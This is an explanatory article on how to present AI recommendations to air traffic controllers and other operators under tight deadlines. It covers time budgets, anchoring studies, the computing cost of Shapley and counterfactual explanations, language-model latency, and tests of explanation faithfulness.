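# Explaining AI recommendations to operators under hard time pressure

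## What time pressure does to a decision made with AI advice

Pilots, air traffic controllers, control-room staff and emergency clinicians often have seconds or minutes to act, and developers are building AI systems that recommend what to do in that time. The *operator* is the person who must accept, reject or change a recommendation, and who answers for the resulting action. An *explanation* is information about why the system recommends what it does, either shown on the spot or taught beforehand. Whether an operator who is nearly out of time can use an explanation is a question for human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) note in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that most research on AI assistance measures only accuracy, with people who can take as long as they like.

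### A sequence change at Alicante

Alicante Airport in Spain has one runway for landings and take-offs. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a prototype for its tower, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which proposes the order in which aircraft use the runway. In the paper's example, one aircraft is about to land, KLM321 is due to take off next, and BAW412 is third, approaching too fast to land. ISA calculates that the gap behind KLM321 will be too small and that BAW412 might have to abort its landing and KLM321 might have to abort its take-off, so it moves BAW412 up to second place. On the controller's screen, the slot numbers start to blink, a magenta box marks the change, and a short line gives the reason, "BAW412 approaching too fast".

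To accept, the controller lets BAW412 land first. To refuse, the controller clicks on KLM321 and clears it for take-off by radio. If the controller does neither, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays.

ISA bases its advice on a landing time predicted by a model that its developers trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, and the prediction may be wrong in unusual wind. From the four-word explanation, the controller knows to check BAW412's speed on the radar. If the speed is normal, the advice is probably wrong and KLM321 can go. If the speed really is high, the controller can hold KLM321 at once instead of puzzling over why the order changed.

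The explanation also contributes to *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A controller who knows that BAW412 is fast can plan the next few movements around it. Stroeve and colleagues describe a scenario in which a controller lacks this awareness. The controller looks away at an event near the runway, misses a sequence change, hesitates over the unfamiliar order and clears the departing aircraft late. By then the arriving aircraft is so close that its crew has to abandon the landing.

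All this happened only in a simulator, where tower controllers tried ISA in eight sessions. According to Stroeve and colleagues, air traffic control rooms and cockpits do not yet use any AI-based system operationally, except for side tasks such as weather prediction.

### The time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the moment a decision becomes necessary and the last moment at which acting still helps. Five things have to fit into it:

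time budget ≥ computing + noticing + assimilating + checking + acting

The system computes both the recommendation and its explanation, and the delay between the two is the *explanation latency*. *Assimilation time* is the time the operator needs to read or hear the explanation and understand it. Checking means comparing the advice with evidence of the actual situation, such as the radar, the patient or the view from the window.

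In an invented case, the system and the operator have 12 seconds in total. The system needs 1.5 seconds to compute, and the operator needs 1 second to notice the result. A 20-word explanation takes 5 seconds to read at about four words a second, and carrying out the action takes 2 seconds. That leaves 2.5 seconds for checking, enough for one look at one instrument. In the table, only the length of the explanation changes.

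| Words in the explanation | Seconds to read | Seconds left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | −2.5 |

If the text doubles from 20 words to 40, an operator who reads all of it acts 2.5 seconds too late, even without checking anything. In practice, the operator would stop reading halfway, or skip the check and press the button.

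Without an explanation, the same operator would have 7.5 seconds to check the recommendation unaided. The 20-word text therefore helps only if it lets the operator do in 2.5 seconds a check that would otherwise take more than 7.5. "BAW412 approaching too fast" plausibly helps, because it takes a second to read and leaves only one number to check. A paragraph on how the model weighs wind and aircraft type probably doesn't.

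The sum only approximates real work, where steps overlap. An experienced controller, for example, may be looking at the radar before the explanation appears. Operators also read familiar phrases faster than the assumed rate and take longer over unfamiliar charts. Speech is slower than silent reading (20 words take 8 seconds at 150 words a minute), but it lets operators make visual checks while they listen.

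A check also has to bring in new evidence. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery crew had about one minute to decide, according to the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They checked by sending the electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. But the computer had already based its classification partly on the missing answer, along with the descending flight path, so the check mostly repeated old evidence. An explanation that named the grounds for the classification could have shown the crew this.

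It might not have changed the outcome. The Patriot applied fixed criteria, not machine learning, and the inquiry found many contributing causes, including a fault in the Tornado's reply equipment and the battery's lack of access to the wider air picture. It also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training discouraged this crew from using the time they had. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

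### What people do when time is short

People adapt to time pressure in fairly regular ways. The study *Preference in the harried eye of the beholder* tracked people's gaze as they chose among brands on a product display. Under time pressure, they sped up, filtered out some of the information and changed how they compared brands. Swaroop and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that the stress of time pressure can also narrow perception and reduce vigilance and working memory.

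Using less information can be reasonable under time pressure. *When time is money* used computer simulations to compare decision rules in settings where delay itself was penalized. The lexicographic rule did well there, though it uses very little information. It finds the most important attribute and chooses the option that scores best on it, without considering the other attributes. A controller who looks only at BAW412's speed is doing something similar. This works as long as speed is the right attribute to look at, and a good short explanation can help the controller identify the right one.

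Anchoring is the more worrying habit. People tend to keep their judgments too close to the first number or answer they see, called the anchor, even when it is arbitrary. The usual explanation is that they start from the anchor and adjusting away from it takes effort, so people short of time stop too soon. Swaroop and colleagues regard an AI recommendation as an anchor, which would mean that a rushed operator sticks to a wrong recommendation more often than an unhurried operator does.

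The evidence for this account's claim about time is mixed. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) reports two online experiments in which lay people predicted when a man at a bus stop would get on his bus. There was no deadline, but in some rounds participants lost points for every second they took. When they started from their own first guess, they moved 50.7% of the way to the correct answer without the time penalty and 31.0% with it. When the experimenters supplied the starting point, they moved 37.2% of the way without the penalty and 28.2% with it. The samples were small, with 24 and 43 people after exclusions.

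Operators face consequences for errors as well as for delay. In those results, participants moved 32.0% of the way from a supplied anchor when they lost points for both errors and time taken, compared with 30.0% when they lost points for neither. The penalty for errors seems to have roughly offset the effect of time pressure, though the margins of error are wide.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, used time limits instead of a price on time and found no evidence that time pressure increases anchoring, the pull of a supplied answer on people's own estimates. They ran four studies with 898 participants in all, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. In the largest, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the top speed of a house cat, after seeing what they believed was another participant's answer. Half of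 them had seven seconds per question. The limit cut the average answering time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, but the supplied answer, which pulled estimates strongly in both groups, did so no more strongly under the limit. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Two of the studies are weak tests because anchoring was inconsistent or absent in them. Even so, the common claim that time pressure makes people cling to the first answer is less certain than papers on AI advice tend to assume.

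Neither result applies directly to a control tower. The anchors in these experiments were designed to mislead, whereas a decent AI system is right most of the time, so staying close to its advice is often sensible. Direct evidence has to come from experiments that combine AI advice with a time limit, and some of those, including Swaroop and colleagues', find that people follow wrong advice more often under pressure.

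### Deadlines, workload and startle

"Time pressure" covers several conditions that affect an operator differently. A hard deadline is a moment after which acting no longer helps. Workload is the share of an operator's mental capacity that current tasks take up, and it can be high even with no deadline near. For example, a controller handling fifteen aircraft may have two minutes for a decision but almost no attention to give it. Acute stress is a reaction to threat. Startle, its most sudden form, can badly impair a pilot's understanding of the situation for some seconds after a lightning strike, however much time is available.

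Shortening the text helps with a deadline, but it may do little for a startled pilot, who first needs to know where to look. The European research project that produced ISA addressed startle with a separate prototype, which detects the reaction in a single pilot and directs the pilot's attention.

Emergencies tend to bring all of these at once. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in the NASA review *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, point out that a crew in trouble must carry out rarely practised procedures and choose a course of action, often under high workload, time pressure and ambiguous indications. A countdown on a laboratory screen reproduces only part of that, and may not even make people feel hurried. In one of Röseler and colleagues' studies, a two-minute limit cut the median time spent from 266 to 124 seconds, yet the two groups rated the time pressure they felt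 almost the same. Experiments with lay people and a timer are therefore much weaker evidence about cockpit emergencies, such as an engine fire, than about deadlines.

### Measuring reliance, workload and situation awareness

*Over-reliance* is following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong or inferior. *Under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. To measure them, experimenters mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how often operators follow the wrong ones and reject the right ones. If an operator gets 40 recommendations, of which 8 are wrong, and follows 3 of the wrong ones and rejects 4 of the right ones, over-reliance is 3 in 8, or 37.5%, and under-reliance is 4 in 32, or 12.5%. If every rejected wrong recommendation leads to the right action, the operator makes 33 correct decisions. A colleague who accepts everything has an over-reliance of 100% but still makes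 32 correct decisions, so accuracy alone would barely distinguish the two. Some researchers report the complementary rates, correct use and correct rejection.

Agreement with wrong advice does not prove that the advice caused the error, since the operator might have made the same mistake alone. Better study designs also record what people decide without the AI. Agreement with ISA is also hard to measure, because doing nothing leaves the new order in place, and a record of the ten seconds looks the same whether the controller agreed or was looking elsewhere. Stroeve and colleagues list over-reliance on ISA as possible but uncertain, and propose putting deliberately wrong advice into future simulations to see whether controllers catch it.

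Researchers measure workload with ratings, performance or bodily signals. The best-known rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people score factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration after a task. Researchers can also measure performance on a small second task, which people do worse on as the main task takes up more of their capacity. One bodily signal is pupil diameter, which increases with mental effort. A rating given after a twenty-minute session can easily miss an overload that lasted four seconds.

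The standard way to measure situation awareness is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator what was happening, what it meant and what would have come next. Another is to ask questions while the simulation keeps running and time the answers, which adds a little workload. Both are awkward for a decision that takes 12 seconds, because the question has to come within those 12 seconds. Measures can also move in different directions, so researchers often collect several together. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026), for example, compared types of explanation in a simulator on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference.

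### Do explanations help in the moment?

Part of the disagreement is about what to call an explanation. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, the engineer Mica Endsley distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency is real-time information about what the system is doing and is about to do, and it supports situation awareness. Explainability mostly concerns what the system has already done, and it builds the operator's mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. The two can overlap. For example, "BAW412 approaching too fast" gives a reason for the advice and also reports the present situation.

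An expert committee adopted the same distinction in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It judged that when time is tight, operators will decide mainly from the real-time display, while explanations will mostly improve their mental models and so help with later decisions. The committee also reported a more sceptical view, which it attributed to 2021 work by Miller, that people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate the system's performance at all. On this view, their understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or from reviews afterwards. The committee left the question open and called for research on it.

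The experiments so far tend to favour showing operators more information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled studies in safety-critical work, about half of them military. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, though results varied between studies. A plausible explanation is that extra information takes effort to read but can spare the operator the effort of working out what the system is doing. However, the review groups its results by type of task, not by the time available, so its average is weak evidence about what happens when an operator has 12 seconds.

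An explanation could also do harm. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which explanations raised trust even though they told people nothing meaningful, which risks over-reliance. Under time pressure this is the worst case, because the operator loses seconds reading the explanation and is then less inclined to check the advice. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities only if some of the advice is wrong, the time limit is enforced, and a correct but late decision counts as a failure.

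## How long an explanation takes to compute

The 12-second example above allowed 1.5 seconds for computing a recommendation and its explanation together. Some explanations take less than a millisecond to compute and others take minutes, depending mostly on how many times the method has to run the model. A recommendation takes one run, and its explanation may need no further runs or thousands, each with slightly different inputs.

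### Simple models, templates and gradients

The quickest explanation comes from a model simple enough to read. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so each product shows what its input contributed. If the weight on excess speed is 0.5 and an aircraft is 30 knots too fast, speed adds 15 points to the model's score. An explanation that gives each input's contribution as a number is called a *feature attribution*. For a linear model, it is exact and takes almost no extra time to compute, but the model's advice may be worse. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, warn that simpler models may miss critical aspects of the controller's job.

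A fixed text template is nearly as fast. The software fills the gaps in a prepared sentence, as ISA does with "BAW412 approaching too fast". But someone has to write the sentences beforehand. If nobody wrote one for unusual wind, the software must omit that reason or use a sentence that doesn't fit.

Gradient methods calculate how much a neural network's output would change if each input changed slightly. This takes one backward pass through the network and about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Mehmeti and colleagues used a gradient to explain an AI agent that steers one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone, choosing at each step between a five-degree turn and the present heading. A bar chart shows the influence of six inputs. Near the zone, its coordinates have the most influence, and later the distance to the target does. Mehmeti and colleagues say that air traffic control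 needs explanations that are both accurate and fast, but they give no timings. The network has only about 17,500 weights, so a gradient should take well under a millisecond.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose a model treats every speed above 160 knots as equally excessive. At 180 knots, a small change in speed doesn't change the model's output, so the gradient for speed is zero even if speed is the only reason for the advice.

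### The Shapley formula and its cost

Shapley values avoid this problem at a much higher price. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide a prediction among its inputs, or features. The value of feature *i* is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins a subset of the others:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

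The sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out feature *i*. Here *d* is the total number of features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when it has only those features. The first bracket is a weight that gives every subset size the same total influence.

An invented model estimates the chance of an aborted landing from speed and wind. Its average estimate is 10% with neither feature, 50% with speed alone, 20% with wind alone, and 70% with both. Speed adds 40 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after wind, so its Shapley value is the average, 45. Wind adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after speed, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 60 points, the gap between 10% and 70%. Shapley values always add up this way, and irrelevant features always get zero. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021)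 attributes the method's popularity to such properties.

Two features have four subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. Twenty features have 2^20 subsets, about 1.05 million, so at one millisecond each the exact values take roughly 17 minutes. Thirty features take about 12 days. Parallel hardware helps, but ten more features cancel out a thousandfold speed-up. A subset may also need more than one run, because most models can't accept a missing input. The usual remedy is to fill the gap with values from past cases and average the results, so using 100 past cases takes 100 runs per subset.

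KernelSHAP, a widely used method, evaluates a random sample of subsets and finds the attributions that fit them best. With 2,000 subsets this takes 2 seconds instead of 17 minutes, but it adds sampling error, so two explanations of the same case can differ. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as long, or 8 seconds.

Estimation error can change which reason an explanation lists first. Suppose the true values are 12 for speed and 10 for wind, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The explanation will then name wind as the main reason about one time in four. In those cases, an operator who reads only the top line would check the wrong instrument.

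The size of the error depends on the model and on the sampling. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that KernelSHAP is exact when the features' effects add up, once the sample contains enough different subsets. On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to reach a given accuracy. A scheme that adds the features one by one, in paired random orders, needed 200 to 500, which takes at most half a second if each evaluation takes one millisecond. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports errors several orders of magnitude below those of an earlier leading method, but only with many samples and where a tree model approximates the original well.

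### Shortcuts and the errors they bring

Many systems that work on tables of measurements use tree ensembles, which add up the answers of many small decision trees. For these models, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values without going through the subsets of features one by one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the algorithm's running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves (end points) per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 elementary steps, which should take a few milliseconds at most.

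But what counts as "exact" depends on how the algorithm handles missing features. The fastest version uses statistics stored in the trees during training, while a slower one averages over a set of past cases. The two give different results when features are correlated, as aircraft type and approach speed are. The fastest version can also give different explanations for two equivalent trees, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026).

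The slower version is getting faster. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the standard software took 90 minutes to explain a large dataset using 100 past cases for comparison. A new algorithm used all the past cases and finished in 162 seconds. In a check, its values differed from the standard software's by at most 0.00001. Wettenstein and colleagues have made the fast version up to ten times faster on ordinary processors, though on some models the gain was only 6%.

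Faster algorithms can also introduce arithmetic errors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tested tree algorithms on ensembles up to 100 levels deep and found that some became unstable, so that the attributions no longer added up to the prediction. Software can catch this by checking the sum before it displays the explanation.

Developers need to time the software they will use. In *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), Shapley values for a 500-tree forest took 1,129 seconds per 100 cases, or about 11 seconds each, far more than the TreeSHAP formula suggests. A faster importance measure took 0.2 seconds per case, but its top features matched the Shapley ranking only 74% of the time.

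Another shortcut, used by FastSHAP, is to train a second neural network on many cases in advance so that it can predict the attributions for a new case in a single run. Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with other methods on small photographs, using a graphics processor that is now several generations old. The times below are their totals for 1,000 images divided by 1,000, so an image processed on its own might take longer. To judge the explanations, they removed the parts of each image that the explanation ranked highest and measured how often a classifier still gave the original label. A lower score means the explanation found parts that mattered.

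| Method | Time per image | Score after removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 milliseconds | 0.42 |
| GradCAM (gradient) | 23 milliseconds | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 55 milliseconds | 0.55 |
| DeepSHAP | 323 milliseconds | 0.65 |
| KernelSHAP | 27 seconds | 0.64 |

KernelSHAP was the slowest method but far from the best on this test, because its default sample leaves a lot of noise in an image. The five methods scored almost the same on a companion test that kept only the highest-ranked parts. DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the network using fixed rules that are exact only for some simple designs. FastSHAP is fast once trained, but training took 11.6 hours, and the predicted attributions are only as good as the training. They may be wrong without any sign of it in situations unlike the training cases, which is when an operator most needs the explanation.

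With precomputation, a tower system could prepare explanations for likely sequence changes while traffic is calm, then display the one that applies. The risk is that the stored explanation is out of date. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers about 360 metres in five seconds, so the explanation may describe a gap that has since changed.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the advice, such as "if BAW412 were 15 knots slower, KLM321 would go first". Finding one requires testing possible changes. With 20 features and ten trial values for each, testing every change to one feature takes 200 runs of the recommender, or 0.2 seconds at one millisecond per run. Testing every change to two features takes 19,000 runs, or 19 seconds, and testing every change to three takes 19 minutes.

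Stopping a counterfactual search early does less harm than stopping a Shapley value calculation early. One run of the model confirms whether a proposed change alters the advice, so a counterfactual from a shortened search can still be true, although a smaller change might have been enough. The search also needs limits on what is physically possible, or it may propose a speed at which the aircraft can't fly.

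### Text from a language model

A language model can turn any of these results into a sentence or write its own account of the reasons. It has to process the prompt, and may also generate hidden reasoning, before the first word of the answer appears. The rest follows at the model's writing speed, which developers measure in tokens per second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

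Processing the prompt can by itself use up the available time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that with reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds to produce its first token with a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds with one of 850,000. A model will therefore answer faster if its prompt contains only the last ten minutes of a patient's readings rather than the whole record.

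Hidden reasoning usually takes longer still. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives speeds for a larger OpenAI model, released in September 2026 and since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra. The model writes 45 to 49 tokens a second at every level of reasoning effort, so a 20-word explanation (about 27 tokens) takes 0.6 seconds to write, but the wait for the first word ranges from 3 seconds to more than 3 minutes.

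The table applies these speeds to the 12-second example. The language model starts when the recommendation appears, after 1.5 seconds. The operator notices the recommendation during the wait, reads four words a second, and needs 2 seconds to act.

| Reasoning effort | Seconds to first word | Seconds left for checking, 20-word text | Seconds left for checking, 4-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
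| Medium | 5.9 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
| High | 36.7 | −33.2 | −29.2 |
| Maximum | 200.4 | −196.9 | −192.9 |

Writing time doesn't appear in the sum because the words arrive about nine times faster than the operator reads them. A model that generates text faster, such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 350 tokens a second (Artificial Analysis, 2026), would save only half a second on the 20 words, and the operator wouldn't notice. Less reasoning does help, but it makes the model less capable. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on Artificial Analysis' general index at maximum effort and 43 at low effort.

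Published speeds also change over time. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* listed the wait at low effort as 2.5 seconds, while the current version lists 3.1. Epoch AI suspects that much of the variation between requests comes from the provider's queues and routing. Designers of a cockpit system would need to know how long the slowest response in a thousand takes, and would probably have to run a smaller model on board.

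If a different model produced the recommendation, the language model may write a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the recommendation was made, and generating the text faster would not fix this.

### How people react to a delay

Waiting also affects what people think of the advice. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 lay people. In the last one, 200 participants saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. They then chose three predictions and earned a bonus for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of the choices, although the response times were assigned at random.

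In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 lay people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot whose first word came after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20, and they found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Trust and the number of prompts did not differ significantly between the delays.

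Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In one of Efendić and colleagues' studies, 79% of the participants who judged an algorithm considered forecasting easy for it, so they gave a slow forecast no credit for effort. People preferred slow forecasts when the researchers described the task as very difficult, but the samples were small and that result combines human and algorithmic forecasts. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 31% of the people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Tan's participants also experienced the delay, while Efendić's only read about it.

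Neither experiment involved professionals or a deadline, so the size of these effects in a control room is unknown. In both, the delay was unrelated to quality but still changed people's judgments. If operators react similarly, their confidence in the same advice could vary with server load. A steady delay would avoid that, and Tan and colleagues cite research in which predictable waits helped people prepare their next action.

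### When the explanation is late

If the explanation takes longer to compute than the recommendation, the system can hold the advice until both are ready, show the advice alone, or show the advice first and add the reasons later. The experiments on delay don't show which option is best, because they delayed the advice itself and didn't time an explanation separately. The time budget partly determines which option to use.

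Holding back the advice until its explanation is ready is harmless when the explanation is a gradient that takes 23 milliseconds. In the 12-second example, the language model at low effort would delay both until 4.6 seconds had passed. Noticing them, reading 20 words and acting would take another 8 seconds, so the operator would finish after 12.6 seconds, too late even without checking anything. When the operator has several minutes, as with many treatment decisions, a short wait may even be useful. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-framed delays helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and reduced over-reliance.

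Advice without reasons leaves the most time for checking, and it may be all that an experienced controller with the radar in view needs. Reasons that arrive later can still help if the operator has time to read them, make a check and act. If the shortest useful check takes 1 second, a 20-word explanation has to appear within 4 seconds of the start and a 4-word one within 8. After that, the software should save the text for the debriefing, because reasons that appear while the operator is acting could distract them or prompt a reversal when it is too late to complete one.

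For time budgets of a few seconds, it is probably most practical to show a template or another fast explanation with the advice and compute a more detailed one in the background. The two explanations then have to agree. If a quick gradient shows wind as the main factor and Shapley values show speed three seconds later, the operator must reconcile them with less time left.

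## Whether a shortened explanation stays faithful

A four-word template has room for one or two reasons, but the model behind it may use twenty inputs. Omitting the other inputs can mislead the operator even if the reasons given are true.

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation reflects what produced the recommendation, while *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and the reasons for it. The worst case for the judge may be when the reasons are convincing but played no part in the prediction. A similar concern arises in aviation, where the European regulator requires explanations to be valid.

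Asking operators whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible words when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would decide better with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

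They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. For some kinds of explanation, researchers can calculate how much information is lost by shortening them.

### How leaving out reasons changes the picture

Many models add up evidence in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a total of *x* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). A total of zero means a probability of 50%, a positive total means more, and a negative total means less.

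In an invented case, a model estimates the chance that an arriving aircraft will have to abort its landing. The baseline, before any inputs, is zero in log-odds. Six inputs contribute +1.2, +0.9, +0.4, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.5, which sum to +0.5, a probability of about 62%. The table adds them one at a time, largest first, as a display with limited space would.

| Reason added | Contribution | Running total | Implied probability |
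|---|---|---|---|
| Excess speed | +1.2 | +1.2 | 77% |
| Short gap to the aircraft ahead | +0.9 | +2.1 | 89% |
| Headwind | −0.8 | +1.3 | 79% |
| Aircraft ahead clears the runway quickly | −0.7 | +0.6 | 65% |
| Runway exit nearby | −0.5 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Wet runway | +0.4 | +0.5 | 62% |

If a display shows only the top two reasons, they imply log-odds of +2.1, or a probability of 89%. Both reasons are real and accurately weighted, but the display leaves out the evidence against. A controller won't add up log-odds, but will see a clear case where the model found a close one. Adding more reasons doesn't steadily bring the implied probability closer to the model's 62%. Four reasons imply 65%, but a fifth lowers the figure to 52%.

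Adding one phrase fixes most of the problem. The inputs that favour an aborted landing total 2.5 and those against it total 2.0, so "Too fast, gap short" could become "Too fast, gap short; nearly as much against, mainly headwind". In the earlier 12-second example, the six extra words cut the time for checking from 6.5 seconds to 5, but the controller learns that the decision is close and that the wind is worth checking. Naming the headwind without "nearly as much against" would still suggest 79%.

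An explanation that gives only one reason can be faithful when that reason decides the outcome. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who applies for a large loan with no credit history. The lack of credit history outweighs everything in the applicant's favour, so it is enough to explain a refusal. They found that many models make decisions that a few features can explain, even when the model as a whole uses many.

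All this assumes that the feature contributions are right. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares the output of the standard SHAP software with exact Shapley values on six datasets, and reports that the software ranked all the features correctly in only 3.53% of cases. Matching the whole order is a strict test, and the figure doesn't show how often the top two features were wrong.

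### Tests of faithfulness

The standard tests remove inputs and watch what the model does. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tasks for models that process text, define two scores:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

Here m(x) is the probability that the model gives its answer when it has the whole input *x*. The explanation cites the inputs *r*. m(r) is the probability with only those inputs, and m(x \ r) is the probability without them. Sufficiency is close to zero if the cited inputs are enough to support the answer, and comprehensiveness is high if the model depended on them.

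Suppose removing an input from the landing model sets its contribution to zero. With all six inputs, the probability is 0.62. With only speed and gap, it is 0.89, so sufficiency is −0.27. Without those two inputs, the total is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17, so comprehensiveness is 0.45.

Low sufficiency scores count as good in this scheme, so an explanation scores better when it supports the answer too strongly than when it supports it too weakly. The misleading pair of reasons would do very well on both tests. For an operator, overstatement is at least as dangerous as understatement, so developers of time-critical systems should look at the size of the gap, 27 points here, and ignore its sign.

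Tests of faithfulness and plausibility can favor different methods, so reviewers who judge by eye might well choose the less faithful one. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of finding the words that led a model to classify a film review as positive or negative, including attention weights, which the network uses to combine words, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's answers on variations of the text. Attention weights agreed better with the passages that people had highlighted, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But LIME was more faithful, since deleting the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention weights.

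As with Shapley values, a tester who removes inputs has to fill the gaps with substitute values, and different substitutes can change the score. Overlapping inputs can also distort the score. If two sensors report the same speed and the model needs only one of them, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so a faithful explanation that cites it scores zero for comprehensiveness. *CID* (2025) notes that these correlations and interactions can make the predicted probability rise and fall as features are removed one by one.

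Another test applies when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a short decision tree that stands in for a neural network. *Fidelity* is how often the two agree:

fidelity = cases with the same recommendation / all cases

A stand-in model can have high average fidelity and still often disagree with the original in unusual cases. If it agrees with the original in 99% of 900 routine cases and 60% of 100 unusual ones, its overall fidelity is 95.1%. But in two of every five unusual cases, it would give the operator reasons for a different recommendation from the one the original made. Even when the two models agree, their reasons may differ. For example, the stand-in may rely on the aircraft's type when the original used its speed.

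No test measures faithfulness directly, and different tests can give different results for the same explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem.

### Short rules with a stated precision

A list of reasons doesn't show an operator when the same reasons would apply again. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed rules instead, such as "if the aircraft is over 20 knots too fast and the gap is under 4 kilometres, the model predicts an aborted landing". Each rule *A* for a case *x* comes with two numbers:

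precision(A) = share of the cases satisfying A in which the model gives the same answer as for x

coverage(A) = share of all cases that satisfy A

The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It runs the model on random variations of the case to estimate the precision of each candidate rule, and keeps the best ones. Among the rules that very probably reach the required precision (95% in the paper), it picks the one with the highest coverage. Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes, which is too long for most of the time budgets considered here unless the software prepares the rules in advance.

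Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted what a model would do in new cases, and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one rule for a model that predicts income, they were right in 100% of the cases they answered, compared with 68.3% after one LIME explanation. They took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. They also answered far fewer cases, 43.1% against 89.2%, apparently because they could tell when the rule didn't apply. After two explanations, the rules no longer gave higher precision (87.4%, compared with 89.9% for LIME), but they were still much quicker to use. None of the students had a deadline or any responsibility for the outcome.

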